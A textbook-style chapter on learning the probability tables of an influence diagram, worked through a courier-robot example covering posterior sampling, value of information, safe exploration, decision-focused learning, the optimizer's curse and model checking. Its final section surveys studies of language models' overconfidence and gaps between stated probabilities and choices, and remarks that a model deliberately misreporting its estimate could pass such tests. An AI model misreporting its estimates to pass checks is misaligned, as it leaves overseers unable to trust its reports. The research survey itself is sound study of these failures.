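Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, uses the agent's own uncertainty to decide how often to explore. On each trip, the robot does the following:

1. It draws one probability for each column from that column's Dirichlet distribution.
2. It solves the diagram as though the drawn tables were true.
3. It takes the best action for the reading it has.
4. It discards the drawn tables and updates its stored counts from the case.

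Let a be the probability drawn for the short route through a clear corridor and b the one for a crowded corridor. After "quiet", the corridor is clear with probability 6/7, so the robot goes short if 6a + b is above 4.9. With flat counts, every value of a and b between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the chance is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1.1+b}{6}\,db = \frac{4}{15} \approx 0.27$$

After "busy", the same calculation gives 0.225. The robot therefore enters the corridor on about one trip in four and first sees the result after four trips on average. If it later has counts of 10 and 2 for the clear corridor but still has flat counts for the crowded one, it enters the corridor after 82% of "quiet" readings. As the counts grow, the draws stay closer to the true values and this share approaches 100%.

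The method escapes the greedy trap because a column with few cases still occasionally produces a high draw. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes a close parallel in online retail, where an agent that sets advertising bids stops getting information about clicks once it bids zero. A single draw that makes a positive bid look worthwhile is enough to restart its learning.

If an episode contains several linked decisions, the agent should keep one set of drawn tables until the episode ends. An agent that drew new tables at each step might set out towards an unfamiliar place and turn back halfway, using up steps without learning anything. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) tests the one-draw-per-episode method in simulations, where it clearly outperformed optimistic algorithms with similar guarantees.

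Posterior sampling ignores how long the agent will be able to use what it learns. On its last trip before retirement, a courier with flat counts would still take the short route after 27% of "quiet" readings, at an expected loss of 2 units each time. It would also do so about as often after "busy", although crowding makes the short route a worse choice in most buildings. If the robot fades all its columns on every trip, the draws for a neglected column spread out again, so it will retry a route it had abandoned, which is useful in a changing building but wasteful in a stable one.

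### What a trial is worth

The value of information puts a price on a trial in units of utility. Perfect knowledge of the short route's two columns would let the robot take the better route after each "quiet" reading, which is worth

$$E\left[\max\left(10\cdot\tfrac{6a+b}{7},\; 7\right)\right] - 7 \approx 0.31$$

per later "quiet" trip, and about 0.23 per later "busy" trip. One trial costs 2 units in expectation. If a single trial revealed both columns completely, it would pay for itself within eight trips.

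But a real trial gives only one outcome. If the robot finds the corridor clear and arrives on time, its counts become 2 and 1, and the short route is worth 6.43 after "quiet", still less than 7. No other result of one trial changes the policy either. A rule that compares the expected reward lost on the next trial with the gain from that trial alone would therefore put the gain at zero and never explore. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) describes a similar failure, in which a one-step rule for setting freight prices can settle on a price that does not distinguish between two models of demand.

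The robot has to value a series of trials, with the option of stopping after bad results, as in the Bayes-adaptive planning described earlier. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) solves the shortest version, with two periods. By its formula, a first trial of an option with flat counts is worthwhile if the known alternative succeeds less than 5/9 of the time. The long route succeeds 70% of the time, so the robot would need more than two trips to make trying the short route worthwhile. A full calculation for Sundays shows that the robot should try the short route only if at least 11 deliveries remain.

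The same reasoning shows which trial to make. When the robot also has to learn its sensor's table, its ordinary trips fit several worlds equally well (see the discussion of missing observations). In one, 73% of "busy" readings mean a crowd, and in another only 27% do. If the robot knows the arrival table, about seven short trips after "busy" would typically favour the true world by 20 to 1. Those trips would lose about 16 units if the first world is true and gain about 2.5 if the second is. A robot that thinks both worlds equally likely would make up the expected loss within about 90 trips.

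### Adding information to the objective

In larger diagrams, computing exact values of information is as hard as Bayes-adaptive planning. A common shortcut is to add a bonus to each action's expected utility, proportional to how much the agent expects the outcome to reduce its uncertainty about the probability tables.

In the courier example, one more case in a flat column gives an expected 0.193 nats of information, as calculated earlier. The long route's probability is already known, so taking it adds no bonus. The robot takes the short route after "quiet" if a nat is valued at more than 2/0.193 = 10.4 units of utility. At counts of 10 and 2 the bonus has dropped to 0.038 nats, so exploration stops on its own as the tables improve.

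The modeller has to choose the weight on information, because there is no natural way to convert nats into punctual parcels. The bonus also ignores whether a table matters to the decision. If the diagram had a table for whether the recipient thanks the robot, the bonus would reward the robot for learning it, although the node is barren and its value of information in utility is zero. The modeller should therefore use the sensitivity limits to find irrelevant tables and leave them out of the bonus.

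An agent moving through the world also has to reach a place where an observation is available before it can make that observation. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, derive a bonus for whole sequences of actions in which each predicted belief depends only on the observations before it. They prove that the usual measure, mutual information between the unknown parameters and the observations, is a special case of this bonus. The bonus works with different kinds of model and different ways of updating beliefs, so a designer doesn't need a new formula for each combination.

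### How the diagram's structure saves trials

An influence diagram lets an agent use results from one situation in another, so it doesn't have to try every action in every situation. When the courier takes the short route after "quiet" and finds the corridor clear, it updates a column that it also uses after "busy". A robot that kept a separate success rate for each pair of reading and route would have to explore the short route separately after each reading.

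The saving grows quickly with size. In an example from Osband and Van Roy, machines stand in a line and each one's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. With ten machines of three states each, a single table over the whole line needs 59,049 columns for each action, while separate tables for the machines need 234 altogether.

They turn this into a bound on regret, the expected utility that the agent loses by following its learned policy instead of the best one. For decision processes in general, with S states and A actions, every algorithm has a regret of order √(SAT) after T steps in at least one problem. If the process instead consists of m tables, each with J columns and K states, and the agent works in episodes of τ steps with rewards on a scale of 0 to 1, then the expected regret of posterior sampling is at most

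$$15\,m\,\tau\,\sqrt{J K T \log(2mJT)}$$

The number of columns J replaces the number of states S, which may be exponentially larger than J. The regret per step also tends to zero as T grows.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The agent knows the graph in advance, and each node has few parents.
- It sees the state of every node after each step.
- It returns to a starting state after every episode.
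- It has a planner that can solve, at least approximately, for the best policy under any set of tables, which may take exponentially long.
- For posterior sampling, the bound is an average over worlds drawn from the agent's own prior, so a bad prior removes the guarantee. The optimistic algorithm has a similar bound that holds with high probability in any world with the given graph.

The courier violates the second assumption on every long trip. The bound's constants are also so large that, for a problem of about the courier's size, with three tables of four columns, the bound exceeds the greatest possible loss until the robot has made about 250,000 trips. The bound shows how regret grows with the size of the tables, but it cannot predict a particular robot's regret. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) proves a worst-case bound that does not rely on the prior, but only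 for a modified version of the method.

Some tables can be learned without exploration. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) studies processes in which part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. An agent can learn that part while always following the best policy under its current estimates, and the main term of its regret bound does not depend on the number of actions. The courier robot can learn the frequency of "busy" readings this way because it gets a reading on every trip. Its choices don't affect crowding either, but it sees crowding only from inside the corridor.

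If the agent does not know the structure, it can try to learn that first. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this for problems where many observations correspond to a few hidden states. The agent works out which observations share a hidden state, then explores with optimistic bonuses that use this grouping. This improves on the best earlier bounds by a factor of √(SA). In the experiments of *Learning to bid and bundle*, a model-free learner needed thousands of selling seasons to come within 5% of the best possible result, while the model-based agent had only three parameters to learn.

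### Waldeck's two grid worlds

Waldeck tested information bonuses on agents that learn their own tables by counting. The agents plan with frozen tables, as described earlier, and move one square at a time in two grid worlds. In each world, an agent has to learn something about the model before it can choose the safe route.

The first world is a foggy maze of 25 squares. The direct route to the goal takes four steps, but one square on it often pushes the agent sideways, and in the fog the agent's position sensor cannot tell five squares apart. A longer route along the top row takes eight steps, the limit for an episode, and the sensor reads every square on it correctly. The agent knows how its moves work but starts with flat counts for the sensor.

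In the second world, a grid of 20 squares, a shortcut ends on ice. From there the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise slides into a dead end. A seven-step detour is completely safe, but the agent starts with flat counts for the six moves along it. With those counts, a planner that uses average probabilities estimates the detour's chance of success at 0.265, so it chooses the shortcut.

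The full planner combines the goal with a penalty for ambiguous readings, a term that favours moves with uncertain results, and two information bonuses, one for the sensor table and one for the movement table. Waldeck compared it with two planners that seek only the goal, a stronger one with a correction that makes it choose a proper plan and a weaker one without it. Other versions remove parts of the full planner. The figures are averages over five runs in the fog maze and three in the detour world.

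| Planner | Fog maze: goals in 100 episodes | Fog maze: goals in last 20 | Detour world: goals in 300 episodes | Detour world: goals by the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 95.8 | 20.0 | 300 | 300 |
| Goal only, stronger | 81.4 | 16.2 | 146 | 0 |
| Goal only, weaker | 47.4 | 9.6 | 158 | 25 |
| Random moves | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Full, without movement bonus | 94.4 | 20.0 | 300 | 300 |
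| Full, without uncertain-result term | 94.4 | 20.0 | 298 | 298 |
| Full, without either bonus | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Full, without either bonus or uncertain-result term | 0 | 0 | 146 | 0 |

In the fog maze, the full planner first entered the fog because every square was equally unfamiliar. Once it had learned that readings there were ambiguous, it switched to the top row, and from about the 30th episode it reached the goal every time. The goal-only planners also updated their sensor tables, but they didn't use those tables to choose a route, so learning could not help them. When Waldeck removed both bonuses, the planner still penalized ambiguous readings. It treated every square it had not visited as maximally ambiguous, so it bumped into the wall beside the start in all 500 episodes. An agent that avoids uncertainty but gets no reward for reducing it can do worse than one that ignores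 uncertainty.

The detour world is weaker evidence for the bonuses. The stronger goal-only planner gambled in all 300 episodes and its movement table ended exactly as it began, which is another form of the courier's greedy trap. But removing the bonuses did not harm the full planner. The untested moves happened to be the safe ones, so the term that favours uncertain results led it along the same route. The planner returned to gambling only when Waldeck removed that term as well. The results therefore show that either term is sufficient here, not that the information bonus is necessary.

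In a variant of the detour world, all four moves from each of the six squares were unknown, rather than only the move along the detour. The full planner reached the goal in only 35 of 200 episodes, compared with 98 for the stronger goal-only planner, which got there by gambling. Without the uncertain-result term, the full planner reached the goal in 159 episodes. With so many unfamiliar moves available, its preference for uncertainty had kept it from reaching the goal.

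Waldeck states three conditions for the advantage. The unknown part of the world must be small enough for the agent to finish learning it, the knowledge must change the best route, and, most importantly, the agent must be able to survive its exploration. The fog maze comes from an earlier study, but Waldeck replaced its four trap squares, which ended the agent's chances, with walls. In the detour world, the only trap is on the ice, where the agent already knows the odds. None of the unknown moves in the main tests could do lasting harm, so the experiments do not show how such a planner would behave if one could.

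### Trials with costly or irreversible outcomes

Suppose an open stairwell lies beside the corridor and a fall would destroy the robot. With 1,000 deliveries to make, the robot has about 3,500 units still to earn at the halfway point. The short route gains 1.14 units after "quiet", so it is worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below about 1 in 3,000 per trip. To be 95% confident of that from its own experience, the robot would need about 9,000 trips by the short route without a fall, which is nine times its total number of deliveries. No exploration method can solve this problem, because the robot would risk losing more by gathering the evidence than it could gain from it.

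Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the extreme case "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Any guarantee of good performance therefore needs a further assumption. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from every error. The regret bounds above assume either that the agent is returned to a starting state or that it can get from any state to any other, and neither is possible for a robot that has been destroyed.

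An agent that is certain to become optimal eventually in any environment a computer could simulate must keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that if such an agent's environment keeps offering ways to be destroyed, and near-perfect reward for ever is not available, the agent will with probability one either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach the things that could destroy it. The theorem concerns agents that act for ever and start with no way to exclude any environment. A courier whose diagram already contains a stairwell, with a large loss attached to falling, is in a better position because it need not test what its modeller has told it.

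**Limits on trials.** The owner can restrict exploration to a fixed number of trips, to parcels that are not urgent, or to actions whose worst outcome is acceptable. Suppose the owner allows five trips by the short route on Sundays, after which the greedy robot chooses for itself. The robot will prefer the short route if it arrives on time on at least four of those trips, which has a 92% chance of happening. With 20 trials, the chance that it comes to prefer the short route is 99%. Limiting the number of trials leaves rare outcomes unlearned. The robot also learns nothing about conditions that don't occur during the permitted trials, such as crowds if it explores only on Sundays.

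Protective equipment can make a trial less damaging without making it less informative. The pads in Poole and Mackworth's example reduce the damage from a fall but not the chance of one, so a robot that wears them while exploring still learns the probability table for accidents.

**Simulators.** In a simulator the robot can fall down the stairs any number of times without damage, but the simulator, like simulated prior counts, reflects whatever its designers got wrong or left out. Plaut and colleagues raise a similar objection to training only in a laboratory, because a general agent will meet unfamiliar situations in use. The courier can use a simulator to rule out routes that fail even there and save its limited real trials for the rest. A simulated success is much weaker evidence than a simulated failure if the designers tended to leave hazards out.

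**Expert advice.** The robot can ask a person what to do in situations it does not recognise. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent must either keep asking for ever or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the expert's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary, harmless setting. The 2025 paper also assumes that what the agent knows about one situation carries over to similar ones, and proves that the agent's average performance then approaches the expert's while it asks less and less often.

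Its bound on total regret grows as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The power is 0.75 with one dimension and 0.95 with ten. With ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the bound on the average loss per step falls by only about half over a million steps. An agent that has to compare situations on many features will therefore need help for a long time.

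Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and the probability that it does so falls to zero over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and it outperformed a weak mentor in a small test world.

An agent learns nothing from watching an expert about the actions the expert avoids. If the dispatcher never sends the robot into a crowd, the "short, crowded" column keeps its prior counts however long the robot watches. This does no harm as long as the dispatcher is right to avoid crowds. But if the horn from the earlier example would get the robot through, neither the robot nor the dispatcher will find out.

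## Checking whether the learned tables serve the decision

After a few hundred trips, the courier's tables are based mostly on its own experience, and its owner wants to know whether they are good enough. One test measures prediction by comparing the tables' probabilities with what happens. Another measures regret, the utility lost by following a wrong policy. Tables can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

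In this example, only the column for the short route through a clear corridor can be wrong, and its true chance of arriving on time is 0.90. Log loss, a common measure of prediction, is the average over cases of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the table gave to what happened. A wrong estimate in this column raises the log loss above that of the true table.

| Estimate | Extra log loss per clear trip | Route after "quiet" | Regret per trip |
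|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.144 | Short | 0 |
| 0.78 | 0.050 | Short | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.072 | Long | 0.64 |

The estimates 0.78 and 0.75 predict almost equally well, but the best route after "quiet" changes at 0.767, so only 0.75 leads the robot to choose the worse route. An estimate of 0.99 predicts worse than either, yet the robot loses nothing by using it because it leads to the same route as 0.78. With any estimate below 0.767, whether 0.75 or 0.10, the robot loses the same 0.64 per trip.

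Correct tables guarantee zero regret. Liu (2026) proves a bound on regret in *Decision-Focused Learning*. For a choice between two options, the bound means that regret cannot exceed the error in the estimated difference between their values. Better prediction therefore lowers this bound, even when regret stays the same.

### Fitting the model to the decision

Decision-focused learning trains a model to reduce regret directly. Liu illustrates this with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather, measured by a number x. A least-squares line fits the cost data well but puts the switch between routes at x = 4 instead of about x = 1. A line that fits much worse puts the switch in the right place and gives nearly optimal decisions.

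To train such a model, a program predicts the unknown values, solves the decision problem with them, computes the regret of the resulting choice and adjusts the model. The adjustment is hard because a small change in an estimate usually leaves regret exactly the same, as the courier's table shows, so the program has no direction in which to adjust the model. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* that smoothing the decision problem does not fix this, because regret stays constant across large regions. They recommend training on a substitute loss with a nonzero slope.

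One widely used substitute is the SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas. For two options it reduces to

$$\max(0,\; g - 2\hat g)$$

where g is the true lead of the better option and ĝ is the estimated lead. After "quiet", the short route's true lead is 1.14. An estimate of 0.75 for the clear corridor gives a loss of 1.43, and 0.78 gives 0.91, so training pushes the estimate upward. The loss reaches zero at 0.83, and training then has no reason to go on to the true value of 0.90.

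*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) offers another way to find a direction, which is to start from ordinary squared error and remove the part that cannot affect the decision. For example, if the courier overestimates both routes by half a unit, none of that error affects its choice.

According to Liu, training on regret can do better than ordinary fitting when the model cannot represent the truth, as when fitting a straight line to a curve. When the model can represent the truth, ordinary fitting learns faster, because regret discards much of the information in each case. The courier's full arrival table can represent any set of probabilities, so counting suits it. Regret would be more useful for a noisy-OR table or for the shared counts in the bridge twin, because their assumptions may be false.

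The courier robot also cannot observe the regret of a trip directly, because regret depends on the outcomes of both routes and the robot sees only one. Most of the research assumes a fixed dataset. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantees for data and objectives that change over time. Its algorithms beat two standard methods on a knapsack problem, in which the learner chooses items to pack within a limit.

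For agents that plan many steps ahead, the corresponding idea is a value-aware model. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loss that compares the true distribution P of the next state with the model's distribution P̂:

$$\max_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \big(E_P[V] - E_{\hat P}[V]\big)^2$$

Here 𝒱 is a set of functions that assign a value to each state. If the model confuses two states that every function in the set values equally, the loss is zero. A related principle, value equivalence, treats two models as interchangeable if they give the same values for a chosen set of policies and value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that fewer models qualify as those sets grow, until only the true one does.

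The best-known example is MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes how MuZero trains its model on rewards and on value estimates from its own search. The learned model is more limited than the principle suggests. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model's prediction errors grew quickly with the number of steps ahead, even for the policy MuZero was following, and that it predicted the value of unfamiliar policies poorly.

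A model fitted to one set of utilities can fail when they change. Suppose the owner starts charging the robot 4 units whenever it enters a crowded corridor. With correct tables, the short route after "quiet" is worth 8.14 − 4/7 = 7.57, so the robot should still take it. With the estimate of 0.78, which caused no loss under the old utilities, the short route appears to be worth only 6.54. The robot switches to the long route and loses 0.32 units per trip.

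A model that stored only each route's value after each reading would do even worse, because it would not contain the probability of crowding and so could not account for the new charge without more trips. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) traces a similar fault in MuZero to its training partly on stored value targets. When MuZero observes a new reward, the targets from situations outside the area of its new experience do not change.

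*DT²* (2026) takes an intermediate position by training digital twins to rank a given set of policies correctly. The courier's estimate of 0.78 ranks all four policies correctly, although it shrinks the best one's lead from 0.64 to 0.06. If an agent's utilities may change, it is safer to fit the tables by counting and use regret only to decide which columns need more cases.

### Why the chosen action disappoints

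Suppose the short and long routes both succeed 70% of the time, and the robot tries each ten times. Each observed rate averages 0.70, but the higher of the two rates averages 0.78. If the robot chooses that route and treats its observed rate as the true probability, it expects 7.8 units per trip but earns 7.0 on average. With ten equally good routes, the highest observed rate would average 0.90.

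Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will disappoint on average, because the agent is more likely to choose an option whose estimate is too high. The effect weakens as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulated figures. If the courier's routes succeed 90% and 70% of the time, the average disappointment after ten trials of each falls from 0.08 to less than 0.04.

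The remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a prior by an amount that depends on its noise. *SAGE* (2026), which corrects the measured gains of prompts that won a series of trials, uses the formula

$$\hat\theta = \mu + b\,(\delta - \mu), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where δ is the observed value, μ the prior mean, τ the spread of true values around it, and s the standard error of the observation. Prior counts do the same job in a probability table, with b = N/(n + N) for N cases and a prior sample size of n. If the courier gives each route 14 on-time and 6 late prior counts, its average estimate for the winning route falls from 0.78 to 0.73.

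A sound prior removes the bias because the posterior mean already uses all the data on which the agent bases its choice. If the routes' true rates vary as the prior describes, then among all the occasions when the estimate is 0.73, the true rate averages 0.73, whether or not the agent chose that route. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) checked this in 10,000 simulated experiments, looking only at results that passed a significance test. Face-value estimates were too high, while estimates shrunk toward the correct prior were right on average. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection.

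Shrinkage can change the choice as well as the forecast. If the short route succeeded on 5 of 6 trips and the long one on 78 of 100, the short route has the higher raw success rate, 0.83 to 0.78. With the same prior counts, the long route has the higher estimate, 0.77 to 0.73. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared several corrections and found that the best one depends on the decision maker's objective and on how large the real differences are likely to be.

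### A checking routine

The owner can check the tables at regular intervals using four kinds of evidence.

The first check is whether each column is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. The robot should log the probability it used before each case, because an estimate that already includes the case will fit it too well. Suppose the column for the short route through a clear corridor gives a 0.90 probability of arriving on time, but the robot is on time in only 40 of the next 50 cases. The standard deviation of the rate over 50 cases is 0.042, so the observed 0.80 is more than two standard deviations too low. About one correct column in 20 will also fail a two-standard-deviation test, so a single failure is a reason to collect more cases before repairing the column.

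Calibration can also catch mistakes about things the robot never sees. The robot that wrongly puts crowding at 0.7 never enters the corridor, but over 100 trips it expects 38 "quiet" readings and gets 56, a gap of almost four standard deviations. A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful, though. A robot that always takes the short route and always forecasts a 66% chance of being on time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast doesn't use the sensor reading.

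Comparing predicted with realised utility tests the whole diagram, but the results are misleading for both estimates from the start of this section. With 0.78, the robot expects 7.06 per trip and earns 7.64, a large gap even though its policy is optimal. With 0.75, it always takes the long route and both expects and earns 7.0, so there is no gap even though it loses 0.64 per trip. Agreement shows only that the robot is right about the routes it takes. The comparison is also slow because single trips earn either 0 or 10, so detecting a gap of 0.64 at two standard errors takes about 180 trips.

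For columns with few cases, the owner can calculate how much the robot loses because of the remaining uncertainty. If the clear corridor has counts of 10 and 2 and everything else is known, the robot loses an average of 0.09 units per trip by not knowing the true probability. If the crowded column had flat counts and everything else were known, the loss would be 0.23, so the robot should explore that column first. The owner should use counts of observed cases in this calculation, since fractional updating can inflate the sample size.

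Finally, before a new policy replaces an old one, the owner can replay the log against both. For each logged trip, the program checks whether the new policy would have chosen the same route, and it uses the outcome only if so. If the robot chose route i with probability pᵢ on that trip and earned uᵢ, the estimated value of the new policy over N trips is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{matching trips}} \frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

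Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the trips on which the old policy took a different route from the new one. The estimate is valid only if the recorded information explains the old choices, which is not true of a confounded log. It also needs some trials of the new policy's actions. Suppose the old policy took the long route except for a random short trip one time in 20. A thousand trips would include only about 28 short ones after "quiet". Separating the short route from the long one by two standard errors would take about 47, or 1,700 trips in all. The replayed trips should not be ones already counted in the new tables, or the optimizer's curse will make the new policy look better than it is.

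| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| A column fits old cases but not recent ones | The world has changed | Fading or resetting counts |
| A column stays wrong despite many new cases | The prior sample size is too large | First values and their weight |
| A large sample size with few observed cases | Missing observations have added false counts | Fractional updating |
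| Logged cases and the robot's own disagree | A hidden factor influenced the logged choices | Use of the log |
| A newly chosen action earns less than predicted | The optimizer's curse | Prior counts |
| Predictions match results, but one action has no trials | Greedy choice | Exploration |
| The tables are accurate, but the utility is low | The robot uses an outdated policy or does not carry out its choices | Deliberation loop and action log |
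| A column's rate differs between groups of its cases | The node lacks a parent | The graph |

### A missing variable or arc

Counting more cases cannot correct a graph that leaves out a cause. Suppose cleaners wet the floor every Friday, one working day in five, and the courier's chance of a punctual arrival through a clear corridor is then 0.4 instead of 0.9. The column's estimate settles at 0.8, and ten thousand more cases would only reduce the uncertainty around that value. Because 0.8 is above the limit, the robot takes the short route after every "quiet" reading. It loses 3.1 units on each such Friday trip, or 0.35 per trip overall.

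If the log includes the day, the agent can test whether an arc from day to arrival would help. With flat prior counts, a column gives a particular sequence of s punctual and f late arrivals the probability

$$\frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!}$$

Suppose the robot was on time on 36 of 40 clear trips from Monday to Thursday and on 4 of 10 on Fridays. With a separate column for each group, the probability of these data is the product of the two columns' probabilities, which is about 60 times higher than the probability with a single column of 40 punctual and 10 late arrivals. The agent should weigh this against a low prior probability for any new arc, because some of the many variables in a log will look relevant by chance. If the prior is 0.1, the odds in favour of the arc are about 7 to 1.

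If nobody has thought of wet floors or recorded the day, the agent cannot test either one. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues built an agent that can learn of such factors from its own trials and from an expert (*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, 2018). In their example, a barley farmer does not know that a fungus exists or that applying fungicide is an option.

If two trials agree on everything the agent believes determines the reward but earn different rewards, the agent asks the expert what else affects the reward. The expert also volunteers advice after a run of poor choices, for instance that applying pesticide would have been better, and this can introduce an action the agent had never considered. If two pieces of advice contradict each other, the agent concludes that the situations differed in a way it can't see and asks what the difference was. Each message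 from the expert introduces at most one new variable, to keep the search for arcs manageable.

To find the arcs, the agent keeps a list of plausible parent sets for each node and updates their probabilities from counts. It then assembles the most probable acyclic graph in which every node leads to the utility.

An agent that adds a new variable has no past values of it to count. Innes and colleagues discard the old cases but keep the old proportions as prior counts. Columns that involve the new variable start with 10 counts for each state. For the courier robot, this would reset the estimated probability of a clear corridor to 0.5 on Fridays and other days alike, and the robot would need about 40 more trips before it used the short route again on ordinary days. Copying the old estimate of 0.8 into both columns with a sample size of 20 would keep the route in use, and about two Friday trips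 at the average rate would correct the Friday policy. Their agent can recover from the reset because it chooses at random on 30% of trials.

They tested it on ten random problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables, of which the agent knew two at the start. After 3,000 pieces of evidence, they measured its regret on rewards from 0 to 50:

| Agent | Regret, easiest problem | Regret, hardest problem |
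|---|---|---|
| Ignores evidence of missing factors | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Learns new factors | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Learns new factors, but discards the old proportions | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Total reward during learning improved much less. On the easiest problem, the agent that learned new factors earned under 1% more than the one that ignored them. More frequent advice didn't help either, because each message replaced a trial.

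The method assumes an expert who knows the whole problem and never errs, and an agent that can observe a variable as soon as it is told the variable's name. It detects gaps from rewards, not from chance events. A courier that is late on some clear trips and on time on others gets no sign of a gap from its rewards, because its table allows for both outcomes. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) extends the approach to problems with several steps and leaves the assumptions about the expert for later work.

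### Testing a language model's stated probabilities

The owner of an agent built on a language model has to check whether the agent's stated probabilities are accurate and whether they guide its choices.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of solving programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated it, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In another test, models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, each with even odds that they could do the work. They gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so their losses came from overconfidence. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failures to accept fewer contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1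 barely changed.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability. An influence diagram can recalibrate it with an ordinary table that treats the stated confidence as a sensor reading. If a model has said "90% sure" 40 times and been right 28 times, the agent should use about 0.7. The table applies only to the question wording used to collect its data, because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, calibration depends on the form of the question.

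*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small models by rewarding confidence that matched their eventual results. This made their previously unreliable confidence a usable early warning of failure without reducing their success. The models got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

If a model's probabilities contradict each other, someone can place a set of bets against it, called a Dutch book, that profits whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and day, and found bets that would have made an average profit of 0.2% of the stake. Contradictions that small would rarely change the courier's route, but the profit was larger than rounding could explain. Probabilities that a program computes from one set of tables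 cannot contradict each other in this way.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probabilities guide choices by asking models for the probability of an illness and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contains everything the model used, the diagnosis should add no information about the patient. Suppose a model gives the courier a 0.14 chance of a crowd on each of 100 trips, then sends it by the short route on 80 of them, 5 of which are crowded, and by the long route on the other 20, 9 of which are crowded. The stated probability is right on average, but the choices show that the model had information it left out of that number.

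All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this test. Adding the diagnosis reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the stronger models' stated probabilities left out little of the information in their diagnoses. In most combinations, the choices moved in the right direction as the probability rose. A model that deliberately misreports its estimate could still pass both tests.

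Newer models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, the game Werewolf and social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number per case predicted most of the answers, and the model's stated probability alone gave over 90% of that predictive power. They also described the same threshold as a probability, as the relative weight of two errors and as betting odds. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the threshold in every form, while weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet.

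Telling a model what to value is a separate problem. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), also by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, took the same models as the first study and inferred from their diagnoses how they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The models struggled to describe these weights or to adopt weights the researchers specified. This is another reason to keep the utility table outside the model and choose the route with ordinary code.

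When an agent still chooses in text, its regret can come from ignoring its own estimates or from not knowing the state of the world. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. After "quiet", a courier that goes long gives up 8.14 − 7.0 = 1.14 units by its own estimates, which is the belief-action gap. Seeing the corridor before choosing would be worth another 0.57, the most that better observations could save. Together they make up the courier's expected loss of 1.71 compared with a robot that knows the corridor's state.

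They measured both parts for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it fetched a key and reached a goal in a grid world. When the model reasoned before each move, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 and the value of knowing the state rose from 0.21 to 0.31. These numbers are rough because the researchers had to infer the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its moves, and the inferred values predicted fewer than half of the moves on new data. But in three examples the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway, and better probabilities would not have prevented that failure.
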